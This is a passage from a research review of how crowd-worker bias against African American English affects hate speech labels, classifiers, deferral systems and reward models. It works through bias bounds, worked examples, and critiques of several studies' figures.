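| Insults | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Other harmless posts | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Accuracy, majority as reference** | | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| **Accuracy, AAE speakers as reference** | | 60% | 100% | 50% |

When workers are scored against the majority's labels, the AAE speaker and the careless worker tie for last place. A filter that removed everyone scoring below 70%, like the one Leonardelli and colleagues used, would remove both and keep the outsiders. (Their own test reduced this risk by using only tweets on which three experts agreed.) The builder couldn't detect the problem from bias scores either, because the majority has marked every AAE post as offensive, leaving no non-offensive AAE posts for measuring a false positive rate.

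Real cases are probably less clear-cut. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white workers' ratings of AAE posts, and the labellers in Chance and colleagues' study often disagreed about slurs used against their own group. One AAE speaker's judgement is therefore not enough to set the reference label, and even a panel may disagree.

### Evidence that would tell error from viewpoint

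The builder could first ask workers to label some posts again, then ask whether they stand by their answers. Chew and colleagues use these two checks to separate four causes of variation, shown here in simplified form.

| Cause | Label on a second attempt | Does the worker stand by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different view | Same | Yes |
| Ambiguous post | May change | Unsure |
| Stable error | Same | No |
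| Passing slip | Usually corrected | Not the mistaken label |

In their example of a different view, one worker labels "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, another labels it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the answer. Their example of a stable error is an imagined worker who thinks sarcasm is offensive but repeatedly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss."

In the invented case, the checks would probably catch the careless worker, whose labels would change the second time. They would miss the outsiders, because someone who doesn't know that AAE uses "ass" for emphasis will misread it again and, when asked, sincerely defend the label. The checks therefore can't distinguish ignorance of a dialect from a difference of opinion.

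To tell the two apart, a builder has to give the worker the missing information, for example by explaining what the post means, and then ask for a new label. A worker who no longer flags the post, but still flags real insults in AAE, had probably misread it.

Written reasons would also help distinguish misreadings from differences of opinion. A labeller who writes "this insults his body" about "I saw his ass yesterday" has misread the post, while one who writes "nobody should use this word, even among friends" about a reclaimed slur is expressing a view. Munir, Mah and colleagues recommend collecting such reasons and letting labellers discuss disputed posts. They cite research from conflict zones where labellers disagreed on up to 71% of hate speech, and argue that discussion among local experts can resolve these disagreements. Discussion can also pressure a minority into giving way, so a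 builder would need to keep the labels from before and after the discussion.

The builder may have reason to exclude even a sincere and well-informed view. For example, workers with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and some of them would presumably repeat and defend those ratings. A platform enforcing a rule against racist abuse would have to overrule those workers.

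## How the worst-case labeller test works and what it bounds

Once a dataset builder has chosen reference labels, the worst-case labeller test can show how biased the dataset would look if the most biased workers had supplied its labels. The resulting gap between groups is usually smaller than the largest gap the labels allow. The builder has to calculate that upper limit separately, and it is often too loose to be useful.

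### From bias scores to one label per post

The builder needs each worker's individual labels, a reference label for each post, and a mark showing which posts are in AAE. The test has four steps:

1. Give each worker a bias score, which is the worker's false positive rate on AAE posts minus the rate on other posts.
2. For each post, keep only the label from the worker with the highest score among those who labelled it.
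3. Measure the gap between the groups in these labels, or train a classifier on them and measure the gap in its predictions.
4. Repeat step 3 with a randomly chosen worker's label for each post, with the majority vote, and with the reference labels.

The random worker is the most informative comparison for the worst-case labeller. Both use one worker's label per post, so any difference between them comes from choosing workers for their bias. Most builders would have used the majority vote. A classifier trained on the reference labels shows how much of a gap would remain without labelling errors, for example because the training data had too few AAE posts.

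Scoring workers by the difference in their accuracy on the two groups could pick the wrong people, because a worker biased against AAE can still label AAE posts more accurately than the other group's.

A harsher version of the test uses a different worker for each group. Suppose one worker flags 50% of harmless AAE posts and 30% of other harmless posts, for a bias score of +20 points. A second worker flags 35% and 10%, for a score of +25. The standard test uses the second worker's labels for both groups, which gives a gap of about 25 points. Using the first worker for AAE posts and the second for the rest would give a gap of about 40 points. This version would suit a platform that sends each group's posts to different workers.

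### The test on the 170-worker labels

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, applied this selection rule to the labels Keswani and colleagues collected from 170 workers. They called the result a "worst case scenario" and again used the Davidson labels as the reference.

Li and colleagues studied active learning, in which a program selects which posts people should label next. They randomly split the 1,471 tweets ten times, each time using 70% for training and 30% for testing. Each run started with five labelled tweets in each dialect and added ten more labels per round for 60 rounds. They compared five ways of choosing the next tweets, such as picking those whose classification was least certain or those expected to narrow the gap in false positive rates.

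They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each dialect against both sets of labels. When the program picked the tweets it was least sure about, accuracy measured against the worst-case labels was lower on non-AAE tweets, and the gap shrank as labels were added. Measured against the reference labels, accuracy was lower on AAE tweets, and the gap grew. A team with only the biased worst-case labels would have thought that collecting more data was solving the problem.

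The study did not include a random worker or a majority vote for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of choosing the most biased workers from the effect of using any single worker's labels. The score it used is also unclear, because "performance disparity" could mean a gap in accuracy or in false positive rates.

The worst-case labels probably came from very few people. Each tweet had about ten workers, so a worker near the top of the bias ranking would supply the worst-case label for almost every tweet they saw. If tweets went to workers at random and everyone labelled the same number, the top 11 or so workers would supply half of the worst-case labels, and the top 35 would supply about 90%. Each of these workers' bias scores would be based on only about 15 harmless tweets in each dialect.

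### An image benchmark built from the least accurate workers

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) used a related design that selects workers for inaccuracy. They were testing CROWDLAB, a method for combining several people's labels with a classifier's predictions, and wanted a dataset with more mistakes than usual. They started from CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 workers had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as ships and frogs. Each of the 10,000 images had about 50 labels.

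Goh and colleagues ranked the workers by accuracy and began with the 25 worst. They then added workers from worst to best, requiring each new worker to share at least one image with someone already included. They stopped when every image had at least one label, which took 511 workers.

Even in this set, called "Hardest", the average worker was about 91% accurate. The images were easy, and covering all of them meant going well beyond the worst workers. The same would happen with the 170-worker data. If we started with the most biased worker and added all of each worker's labels, we would need roughly half the workers to cover every tweet. Choosing a worker separately for each tweet keeps the labels much more concentrated among the most biased workers.

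Selecting for inaccuracy would also be a poor test of labelling bias. It would select a careless worker whose mistakes fall evenly on both groups before a more accurate worker whose mistakes all fall on AAE posts. The resulting labels could contain many errors but no gap between the groups. The design is better suited to its original purpose of testing how well methods for combining labels handle mistakes in general.

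### Three workers and 40 harmless posts

An invented example shows why the most biased worker does not always give the worst label. Workers P, Q and R have bias scores of 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05. All three label the same 40 harmless posts, half of them in AAE. The table shows how many posts each combination of workers flagged.

| Flagged by | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 0 |
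| P and R | 1 | 1 |
| P only | 5 | 1 |
| Q only | 2 | 2 |
| R only | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody | 9 | 14 |
| **Total** | 20 | 20 |

P flags eight AAE posts and two others, which gives the score of +30. Since P has the highest score and labelled everything, the test keeps P's label on every post. (In a real dataset, different workers label different posts, so the labels would come from more than one person.)

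But P is right not to flag three AAE posts that Q or R flagged. One of them might be "I saw his ass yesterday", if P knows the construction and Q does not. P also flags two non-AAE posts that at least one other worker did not flag, and these mistakes narrow the gap.

The worst label avoids both problems. It marks an AAE post as offensive if any labeller flagged it, and any other post only if every labeller did. The next table compares the ways of choosing labels.

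| Labels used | AAE posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Majority vote | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Random worker, on average | 23% | 12% | 12 |
| Worst-case labeller | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Worst label | 55% | 0% | 55 |

The test finds a gap of 30 points, but a gap of 55 points is also consistent with the same labels. Of the 25-point difference, 15 points come from the three AAE posts that P labelled correctly and 10 from the two other posts that P flagged.

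### The largest gap the labels allow

The worst label gives a true upper limit for any rule that chooses among the labels workers gave. With offensive coded as 1 and non-offensive as 0, let max(i) be the highest label that any worker gave post i, and min(i) the lowest. Whatever rule the builder uses:

min(i) ≤ chosen label for post i ≤ max(i)

Averaging over each group's posts gives:

share of AAE posts flagged ≤ average of max(i) over AAE posts

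share of other posts flagged ≥ average of min(i) over other posts

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the limit:

gap ≤ share of AAE posts that anyone flagged − share of other posts that everyone flagged

The worst label reaches this limit exactly, so no smaller limit could hold for every rule. In the example, 11 of the 20 AAE posts had a flag from at least one worker, and none of the non-AAE posts had a flag from every worker, so the limit is 55 points.

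The same reasoning gives a limit in the opposite direction:

gap ≥ share of AAE posts that everyone flagged − share of other posts that anyone flagged

In the example this is 0% − 30%, or −30 points. The two limits are 85 points apart, which is the sum of the shares of AAE posts (55%) and other posts (30%) on which the workers disagreed. If workers agree on nearly every post, the choice of rule can make little difference.

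The limits apply to a random worker's label, the majority vote and any weighted vote, because each always gives a label that at least one worker chose. They do not apply to CROWDLAB's method, which also uses a classifier's prediction and so can give a label that no worker chose.

For false positive rates, the builder needs reference labels to know which posts are harmless. The same limits apply to the difference in the share of all posts labelled offensive, for which the builder needs only the workers' labels and the group marks. The demographic parity gap ignores the direction of this difference, so its upper limit is the size of whichever limit is further from zero.

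The limits apply only to these posts and labels. New workers may flag harmless AAE posts that none of the earlier workers flagged.

### Why more workers make the limit looser

An extra label on a post can raise the highest label or lower the lowest one, but never the reverse. Collecting more labels can therefore only loosen the limit. If each worker makes a mistake with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n workers is wrong about a post is:

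1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The average error rate in the 170-worker study was 22% to 24%, depending on the dialect. The table uses 22% for harmless posts in both groups, so none of these workers is biased.

| Workers per post | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that at least one worker flags | 22% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| Posts that every worker flags | 22% | 1% | 0.05% | almost 0% |
| Largest gap allowed (points) | 0 | 51 | 71 | 92 |

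With ten workers per post, the labels allow a gap as large as 92 points even though every worker treats the two groups alike, so a high limit is not evidence of bias.

Real data can give similar results. In the German newspaper comments that Assenmacher and colleagues collected, 34% of comments were rejected by at least one of five workers, but only 0.5% were rejected by all five. If those comments were split at random into two groups, the worst label would produce a gap of about 33 points between the groups, even though they do not differ.

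But real mistakes are not independent, because some posts mislead many workers at once, and this makes the limit somewhat tighter. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 50,000 images from the same ten categories that Goh and colleagues used. They built a "Worst" set, which uses a wrong label for every image that at least one worker got wrong. This is close to the worst label described here, but it increases errors of every kind, not specifically the gap between two groups.

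Individual workers were wrong on about 18% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, about 44% of the labels in the worst set would have been wrong, and the actual figure was 40%. The majority vote was wrong on 9%. Extra labels therefore reduced errors in the majority vote but increased them in the worst set.

Mistakes in the 170-worker study seem to cluster more strongly. If ten workers each made independent mistakes on 22% of tweets, their majority would be wrong on about 3%, but the actual majority was wrong on about 13%. These figures would roughly fit a pattern, among others, in which workers mislabel 13% of tweets 70% of the time and the rest 15% of the time. At least one of ten workers would then be wrong on about 83% of tweets, compared with 92% if mistakes were independent, so the limit would still be very loose.

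A gap near the limit is also extremely unlikely to arise by accident. The 170-worker data include about 245 harmless tweets in each dialect. If a builder repeatedly chose one worker at random for each tweet, about 95% of the resulting gaps would fall within roughly 7 points of the average. The worst label requires someone to choose the most damaging answer for every tweet, with opposite choices for the two groups.

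### When the highest score is mostly luck

The worst-case labeller test has a different problem, which is that the worker with the highest measured bias often scores highest by chance. At the estimated 87 posts per worker in the 170-worker study, an unbiased worker's bias score has a standard error of about 16 points. The highest score among three such workers would average about +14 points, and among ten, about +25.

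If the builder scores and tests workers on the same posts, this luck affects the result. A worker who happens to flag several harmless AAE posts gets a high score because of those flags, and the test then uses the same flags as its labels. With ten unbiased workers per post, this could produce a gap of about 25 points.

Choosing the worst worker on one set of posts and scoring them on another solves the problem, because a worker who was unlucky on the first set will not usually be unlucky on the second. If all workers were unbiased, the test would find no gap on average. If workers do differ, the gap reflects bias that carries over to new posts. Suppose their true bias scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured score among ten workers would average about +29, but that worker's true score would average only about +8.

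Li and colleagues appear to have scored workers on the same tweets whose labels they then selected, so luck probably enlarged the gap in their worst-case labels. This matters less for studying the effects of biased training labels, which was their purpose, than it would for estimating how biased the workers were.

A builder with few labels can split each worker's posts into two halves, score on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves. Alternatively, the builder can recalculate each worker's score for every post, leaving that post out. The post's own label then can't affect which worker the test chooses, and each score still uses nearly all of the worker's labels.

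Even with separate posts, the test will tend to choose workers who labelled few posts, because their scores are more likely to be extreme. An unbiased worker who labelled only 20 of the balanced tweets would have seen about three harmless ones in each dialect, and their score would have a standard error of about 34 points, compared with about 15 for a worker who labelled 100. Requiring a minimum number of posts would help, as would moving each score towards the average, with noisier scores moved further.

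### Biased reference labels

Biased reference labels can make the test choose the wrong worker even if every worker has labelled many posts. Suppose 20 AAE posts are all harmless, but an earlier majority vote labelled 12 of them offensive. Only the other eight count towards the false positive rate. Workers S and T below each flag 5% of harmless posts from the other group, where the reference labels are correct.

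| | Worker S | Worker T |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 12 mislabelled posts | 12 | 4 |
| Flags on the 8 correctly labelled posts | 2 | 4 |
| True false positive rate on AAE | 70% | 40% |
| Measured false positive rate on AAE | 25% | 50% |
| True bias score (points) | +65 | +35 |
| Measured bias score (points) | +20 | +45 |

S mislabels the same posts as the earlier majority, so most of S's mistakes count as correct. T makes fewer mistakes, but more of them fall on posts that the majority labelled correctly. The test would select T, although S is much more biased.

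Li and colleagues argue that the Davidson labels are a reasonable reference because the original workers were told to consider context. They accept that these labels may also be biased, and say that this would make the problem look smaller than it is. That is true for S, but T's bias looks larger than it is, so the error can go either way for an individual worker.

Bias in the Davidson labels is a realistic concern. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites findings that widely used hate speech datasets associate features of AAE with toxicity, and that classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets were all biased against AAE tweets.

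A more detailed reference label may help. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) uses the hate speech corpus that Kennedy and colleagues built to test a method for removing mislabelled posts. The corpus has an ordinary label for each comment and an improved one based on eight aspects of hate speech, such as whether the comment incites violence or humiliates people. A builder could score workers against the improved label, though collecting it costs much more. The improved label also comes from crowd workers, so people who misunderstand a dialect could still misjudge several of the aspects.

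### Mistakes that every worker makes

The test can reveal only differences between workers. Suppose P, Q and R from the earlier example all wrongly flag the same four AAE posts, which none of them had flagged before. Each worker's false positive rate on AAE rises by 20 points, and so does every gap in the comparison except the one for the reference labels. The worst-case labeller now has a gap of 50 points and a random worker has a gap of about 32, so the difference between them is still about 18 points.

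A builder who looked only at that difference would miss the shared bias. With reference labels from people who understand the posts, the builder would at least see that the random worker and the majority vote also had large gaps. Using the workers' own majority vote as the reference would hide the bias here too.

In the images that Wei and colleagues studied, all three workers agreed on about 60.3% and were all correct on 59.8%, so they gave the same wrong answer on only about 0.5%. Shared mistakes are probably more common on AAE posts, partly because workers choose between only two labels. Singer and colleagues show that a majority vote can increase a bias that workers share.

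### From the label gap to the classifier's gap

Even if the gap in the labels is measured accurately, a classifier trained on them can have a different gap in its predictions. A classifier learns from patterns across many posts and usually predicts whichever label seems more likely. Suppose it cannot tell apart harmless AAE posts that use a certain construction. If workers flagged 40% of these posts, the classifier will flag none of them, because "non-offensive" is the more likely label. If workers flagged 60%, it will flag all of them. Most classifiers have more information than this, but the same effect can make the gap in their predictions smaller or larger than the gap in their training labels.

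Wei and colleagues' results show how far a classifier's error rate can differ from the error rate of its training labels. They trained a standard image classifier on each set of labels and tested it on correctly labelled images. It was 93% accurate after training on correct labels, 88% after training on majority votes, and 85% to 86% after training on a single worker's labels. In the worst set, 40% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier trained on it was wrong on only 22% of the test images. With the best training method designed for faulty labels, a classifier trained on the same set reached about 93% accuracy, so the result also depends on the training method.

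A classifier's accuracy depends on which images are mislabelled as well as how many. Wei and colleagues made an artificial version of the worst set. They kept the rate at which each category was confused with each of the others, but assigned the mistakes to random images within each category. The standard classifier was 9 percentage points more accurate when trained on the artificial set than on the real one. People's mistakes were concentrated on images with misleading features, and a classifier can learn to associate those features with the wrong label.

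Workers' mistakes on AAE posts are tied to particular words and constructions, so they probably behave like the human mistakes in that experiment. A gap caused by repeated misreadings should therefore affect a classifier more than an equally large gap caused by chance. This is another reason to score workers on separate posts, since doing so tends to select workers whose mistakes follow a pattern.

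The builder still has to measure the classifier's gap directly, on new posts and against the reference labels. Testing the classifier against the worst-case labels would give it a higher score for copying the most biased workers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this test also made the wrong dialect look disadvantaged.

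## What biased labels do to the classifiers trained on them

Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets (cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). It is hard to tell how much of that gap came from the workers' labels, because keyword searches for slurs had also filled the datasets with unusual AAE tweets. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of labels by keeping the posts the same and changing who labels them, or by simulating labellers with a known bias. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used classifiers that are now obsolete.

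### Classifiers trained on one group's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained separate classifiers on men's and women's toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. Ten workers had rated each comment. For each comment, Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings at random from the men's ratings, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same for women and for a mixed group, and repeated this to get ten training sets for each group. The classifiers used logistic regression on single words and word pairs. The table shows the share of toxic comments they caught.

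| | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on women's labels | 47% | 43% |

The source of the test labels affected the classifiers' scores about four times as much as the source of the training labels. Classifiers trained on women's labels scored one point higher than the others on both women's and men's test labels, so there is no sign that they had learned anything specific to how women label.

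The lower scores on women's labels may be partly due to noise. About 29% of the workers were women and 56% were men, so a typical comment's female rating came from about three people and its male rating from five or six. An average over fewer people is more likely to put a comment in the wrong class. If a harmless comment is labelled toxic in the test set, a classifier will usually classify it as harmless, and this counts as missing a toxic comment.

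The classifiers that Binns and colleagues trained missed more of the comments that women had rated toxic, but their error rates on harmless comments were similar for both sexes. These results don't show, as Binns and colleagues suggest, that the classifiers were unfair to women because they wrongly flagged more comments that women had found inoffensive.

In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) compared workers by gender, first language, age and education. They used the Wikipedia comments that workers had labelled for personal attacks, keeping only those with at least six labels from each of the two groups being compared. This left 2,547 to 8,478 comments per comparison. They trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels, using the small language model DistilBERT and drawing six workers per comment again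 for each classifier.

If a classifier learns the view of the group that labelled its training data, it should predict that group's labels better than the other group's classifier does. The table gives this lead in F1 points, calculated from the published scores. The last row covers the lenient and strict workers whom Wich and colleagues identified in the same dataset.

| Groups compared | Lead on the first group's labels | Lead on the second group's labels |
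|---|---|---|
| Men and women | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Native and non-native English speakers | +4.6 | −3.2 |
| Under 30 and over 30 | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| High school or less, and further education | +4.6 | −3.1 |
| Lenient and strict | +16.5 | +15.9 |

Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted even non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels did. Similarly, classifiers trained on labels from workers with less education were better at predicting even the more educated workers' labels. In both cases, the better classifiers also caught more attacks. Native speakers and less educated workers may have flagged more comments, which would have given the classifiers more examples of attacks to learn from.

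Averaged over the two test sets, the lead is between 0.4 and 1.6 points for the demographic groups and about 16 points for the lenient and strict workers, whom Wich and colleagues chose because they made opposite errors. The small demographic leads fit the surveys, in which workers' backgrounds explained little of how they labelled.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues report highly significant differences for language, age and education. But the 20 classifiers for each group were trained on the same comments, labelled mostly by the same workers, so other native speakers or older workers might not show these differences.

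*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) proposes training one toxicity classifier on every group's labels without merging them by majority vote. The classifier predicts how each group of labellers would judge posts about each target group, so a platform can give priority to the judgments of people a post might harm. This preserves minority views that a majority vote would discard, but the platform still has to decide whose views should count.

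### A few clean labels and many biased ones

A developer who knows that most of a dataset's labels are biased may be able to afford better labels for only a small part of it. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, tested several ways of training on such a mixture. They started with Civil Comments, almost two million online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and treated those labels as clean.

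Each biased label is the average prediction of nine copies of BERT that were trained on other comments, with training stopped early. Models trained on this dataset tend to exaggerate the link between toxicity and mentions of certain identity groups, so these labels are more biased than the originals. The final training set had 46,232 clean labels (5%) and 878,620 biased ones (95%).

Nanda and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Training on the clean labels alone gave about 94.2%, and so did training on all the labels without distinguishing the clean ones. Training on all the labels and then further on the clean ones worked best, giving 94.9%.

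The extra training on clean labels made the classifier more accurate but no less biased by one important measure. Nanda and colleagues compared random harmless comments that mentioned an identity group with random harmless comments that did not. An unbiased classifier would score the comment that mentioned a group as more toxic 50% of the time. The classifiers they trained did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, depending on the training method. Training on clean labels alone gave the lowest figure.

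Adding 19 times as many biased labels therefore increased this bias by at most half a point, and nearly all of it was present without them. The bias could have come from the human labels or from BERT's earlier training. Alternatively, harmless comments that mention identity groups may really be closer to the borderline on average.

The biased labels in this experiment were also fairly good, agreeing with the clean ones about 95% of the time. When Nanda and colleagues raised the agreement to 95.5%, the advantage of further training on clean labels fell from 0.6 points to 0.1. More strongly biased labels could give quite different results.

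A classifier can also learn to associate a group's name with hate speech when the labels are correct. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each on posts from the social network Gab. All three produced more false positives on posts mentioning groups stereotyped as less competent. The researchers identified these groups from the words that tend to appear near each group's name in Wikipedia.

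The effect was strongest for BERT and weakest for a classifier based on word counts. The word-count classifier had not been trained on other text, so it must have learned the pattern from the posts and their labels. But the labellers had marked posts about these groups as hateful more often, possibly because more of those posts were hateful. A classifier can learn that association and apply it to harmless posts even if every label is correct.

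### Passing hard posts to people

A platform can also limit the damage from a poor classifier by having it pass hard posts to people, which researchers call deferral. Keswani and colleagues developed a version for several labellers with different strengths in the 2021 paper for which they collected the 170 workers' labels. It trains a classifier together with a second program, the deferrer, which reads each post and gives every labeller a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier gets a weight too. With labels coded 1 or 0 as before, the system calls a post offensive if:

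sum of (weight × label) > 0.5

During training, the system compares its decision with the reference label. The deferrer then raises the weights of labellers who flagged the post if it is offensive, and lowers them if it is harmless. Because the weights depend on the post's text, a labeller can have a high weight for some kinds of post and a low one for others.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the decisions are. This can leave one dialect with many more errors than the other, so Keswani and colleagues also tried minimising the loss for whichever dialect was worse off:

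minimise max(loss on AAE posts, loss on other posts)

With two groups, "minimax" training, which minimises the worse-off group's loss, provably never leaves a larger gap in loss between them than ordinary training does. Ordinary training finds the lowest average loss, so if the worse-off group's loss falls, the other group's cannot fall too. The guarantee covers loss on the training data but does not extend to accuracy on new posts.

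Keswani and colleagues tested the system on the roughly 25,000 Davidson tweets with 20 simulated labellers, 15 of them biased against AAE. For each of these 15, they drew an accuracy between 60% and 100% for non-AAE tweets, then a lower accuracy of at least 60% for AAE tweets. The other five were biased the opposite way. On average, a labeller was 10 percentage points less accurate on one dialect than on the other. The table shows average accuracy over 100 repetitions.

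| Who decides | Overall | AAE | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Five random labellers | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Random labellers who are better at the tweet's dialect | 88% | 93% | 86% |
| A fixed committee of the most accurate labellers | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Deferral, ordinary training | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Deferral, minimax training | 98% | 97% | 98% |

Minimax training did best, but a fixed committee of the most accurate labellers came within two points of it. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing who was accurate, which both methods estimated from the reference labels. Deferral's main advantage was that it spread the work over more people.

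The published accuracies for the random committees do not match what the design implies. A randomly chosen labeller would be right on about 72.5% of AAE tweets and 77.5% of the others, so a majority vote of five should be right on about 87% and 92%. The published figures are 85% and 83%, which show no disadvantage for AAE, although an appendix to the paper reports that random committees were less accurate on AAE. For the classifier alone, the paper's text gives accuracies of 84% on AAE tweets and 91% on the others, but the table gives roughly the reverse.

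Accuracy is a weak test of bias against AAE on these tweets. Since 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test data are labelled toxic, a classifier that flagged every one would be about 97% accurate on them, with a false positive rate of 100%. Keswani and colleagues do not report false positive rates, so we can't tell from these results whether deferral protected harmless AAE tweets.

### Deferral with real workers

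The gains were smaller when Keswani and colleagues replaced the simulated labellers with the 170 Mechanical Turk workers. The classifier alone matched the reference label on 78% of tweets, and deferral raised this to 85%. That was no better than a simple majority vote of all the workers who labelled each tweet, which matched the reference label on about 87%.

Minimax training made no difference either. Accuracy was 83% on AAE tweets and 87% on the others with both ordinary and minimax training. The classifier alone had been 4 points more accurate on AAE tweets, but the standard errors were 2 to 5 points, so none of these gaps is clearly real.

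The deferrer had only a few dozen labels from each worker to learn from, and the differences between a worker's scores on the two dialects were mostly due to chance. The simulated labellers, by contrast, had real gaps between the dialects that averaged 10 points, and each could label every tweet.

Small committees of workers also did worse than the classifier alone. Keswani and colleagues needed to draw about 60 workers per tweet to match or beat it. Only about ten of the 170 workers had labelled any given tweet, so 60 random draws would include about three who had.

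### When biased people also supply the training labels

All the deferral results so far used reference labels for training. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines the case where there are no reference labels and the people who handle the hard posts also provide the training labels.

In their simplest example, a share a of the labellers is biased against AAE. These labellers are always right about non-AAE posts but no better than a coin toss on AAE posts. The others have the opposite weakness. At the start, the system gives each post to one random labeller, so:

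accuracy on other posts = a + 0.5(1 − a)

accuracy on AAE posts = (1 − a) + 0.5a

gap = a − 0.5

If 75% of the labellers are biased against AAE, accuracy is 87.5% on other posts and 62.5% on AAE posts, a gap of 0.25.

Training does not shrink this gap on average. The system has no reference label, so it treats the chosen labeller's answer as correct and raises that person's weight even if the answer was wrong. Suppose there are m labellers with equal weights. The chosen one gains an amount d, and each of the others loses d/(m − 1) to keep the total the same. For any one labeller:

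expected change in weight = (1/m) × d − ((m − 1)/m) × d/(m − 1) = 0

The average gap also stays the same in later steps. All labellers start with the same weight, and the updates don't depend on who is right, so the labellers biased against AAE keep 75% of the total weight on average. A single run can still drift from this average, because labellers who gain weight early are chosen more often and then gain more.

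This argument assumes the system asks one person at a time. With a committee, labellers who are right will usually agree with the majority more often than those who label at random, so training can shift weight towards the accurate labellers. If most of the committee misreads AAE in the same way, training will shift weight towards the labellers who share that misreading.

### Matching posts to suitable labellers

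Keswani and colleagues' solution is to give suitable labellers more weight from the start. In the example above, suppose that labellers who are good at a post's dialect have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of g. With 75% of labellers biased against AAE, the starting accuracy would be:

| Weight of unsuitable labellers (g) | AAE posts | Other posts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no matching) | 62.5% | 87.5% | 25 |
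| 0.5 | 70% | 93% | 23 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 97% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | 10 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Halving the weight of unsuitable labellers hardly narrows the gap, because they still have most of the weight on AAE posts and because accuracy on other posts rises as well. (The 2022 paper says that the gap is always at least g/2, but this can't be right, since it would mean a gap of at least 50 points without matching.)

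However, training can amplify a small difference in labellers' starting weights. In another simulation, two labellers were each always right about one cluster of data points and right only 20% of the time about the other. With equal starting weights, the system was 60% accurate. When the better labeller for each cluster started with a weight of 0.6 and the other with 0.4, accuracy reached 92% in one run. The labeller with more weight decided the training label, so that labeller seemed to be right and gained more weight. If the worse labeller started with more weight, that advantage would presumably grow in the same way.

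The builder therefore needs a reliable way to identify suitable labellers. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking workers which dialect they write in, or checking their answers on a small set of posts with trusted labels. Checking answers is probably safer, as long as the set includes enough harmless AAE posts to show which workers misread them.

### A probable mix-up of the two dialects

Keswani and colleagues also tested matching on the Davidson tweets, with 40 simulated labellers and no reference labels for training. Thirty were familiar mainly with non-AAE tweets and ten mainly with AAE. Each labeller was 30 points less accurate on the unfamiliar dialect. Committees of five decided each tweet by majority vote.

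The paper reports that random committees were right on 87% of AAE tweets and 66% of the others. This is surprising when three quarters of the labellers were worse at AAE. On the familiar dialect, accuracy averaged about 80.7% for the 30 labellers and 82% for the ten. A random labeller's expected accuracy is therefore:

AAE: 0.75 × 0.507 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.585

other: 0.75 × 0.807 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.735

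If one labeller is right with probability p, independently of the rest, the majority of five is right with probability:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

This gives about 0.66 for AAE tweets and 0.88 for the others, almost exactly the published figures with the dialects reversed.

The stated share of AAE tweets also seems to be reversed. The 2022 paper reports about 64%, but the 2021 paper reported 36% for the same dataset and dialect model. The published overall accuracy of 79% fits only if the larger group had the higher accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the 2022 paper swapped the two groups' names throughout these results. The table below swaps them back.

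| Method | AAE | Other | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random committee | 66% | 87% | 21 |
| Matching sets the starting weights only | 72% | 88% | 16 |
| Matching fades out gradually | 72% | 90% | 18 |

In both matching rows, the system had information on only two suitable labellers for each dialect. This information added only about 2 points to the roughly 70% that training without matching reached on AAE. The gap narrowed further as Keswani and colleagues identified a larger number of suitable labellers, especially when matching set only the starting weights. With the names corrected, the results support the paper's argument better than the published results do, because AAE is now the dialect that the labellers' bias harms and matching helps.

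### AAE in reward models

Developers now also use people's judgements to train chatbots. Workers choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then use this model's scores to train the chatbot, so a bias in the reward model could affect every conversation.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE, for example by dropping "is" from some sentences. Every model picked the preferred answer less often in AAE, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. The models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the prompt was in AAE.

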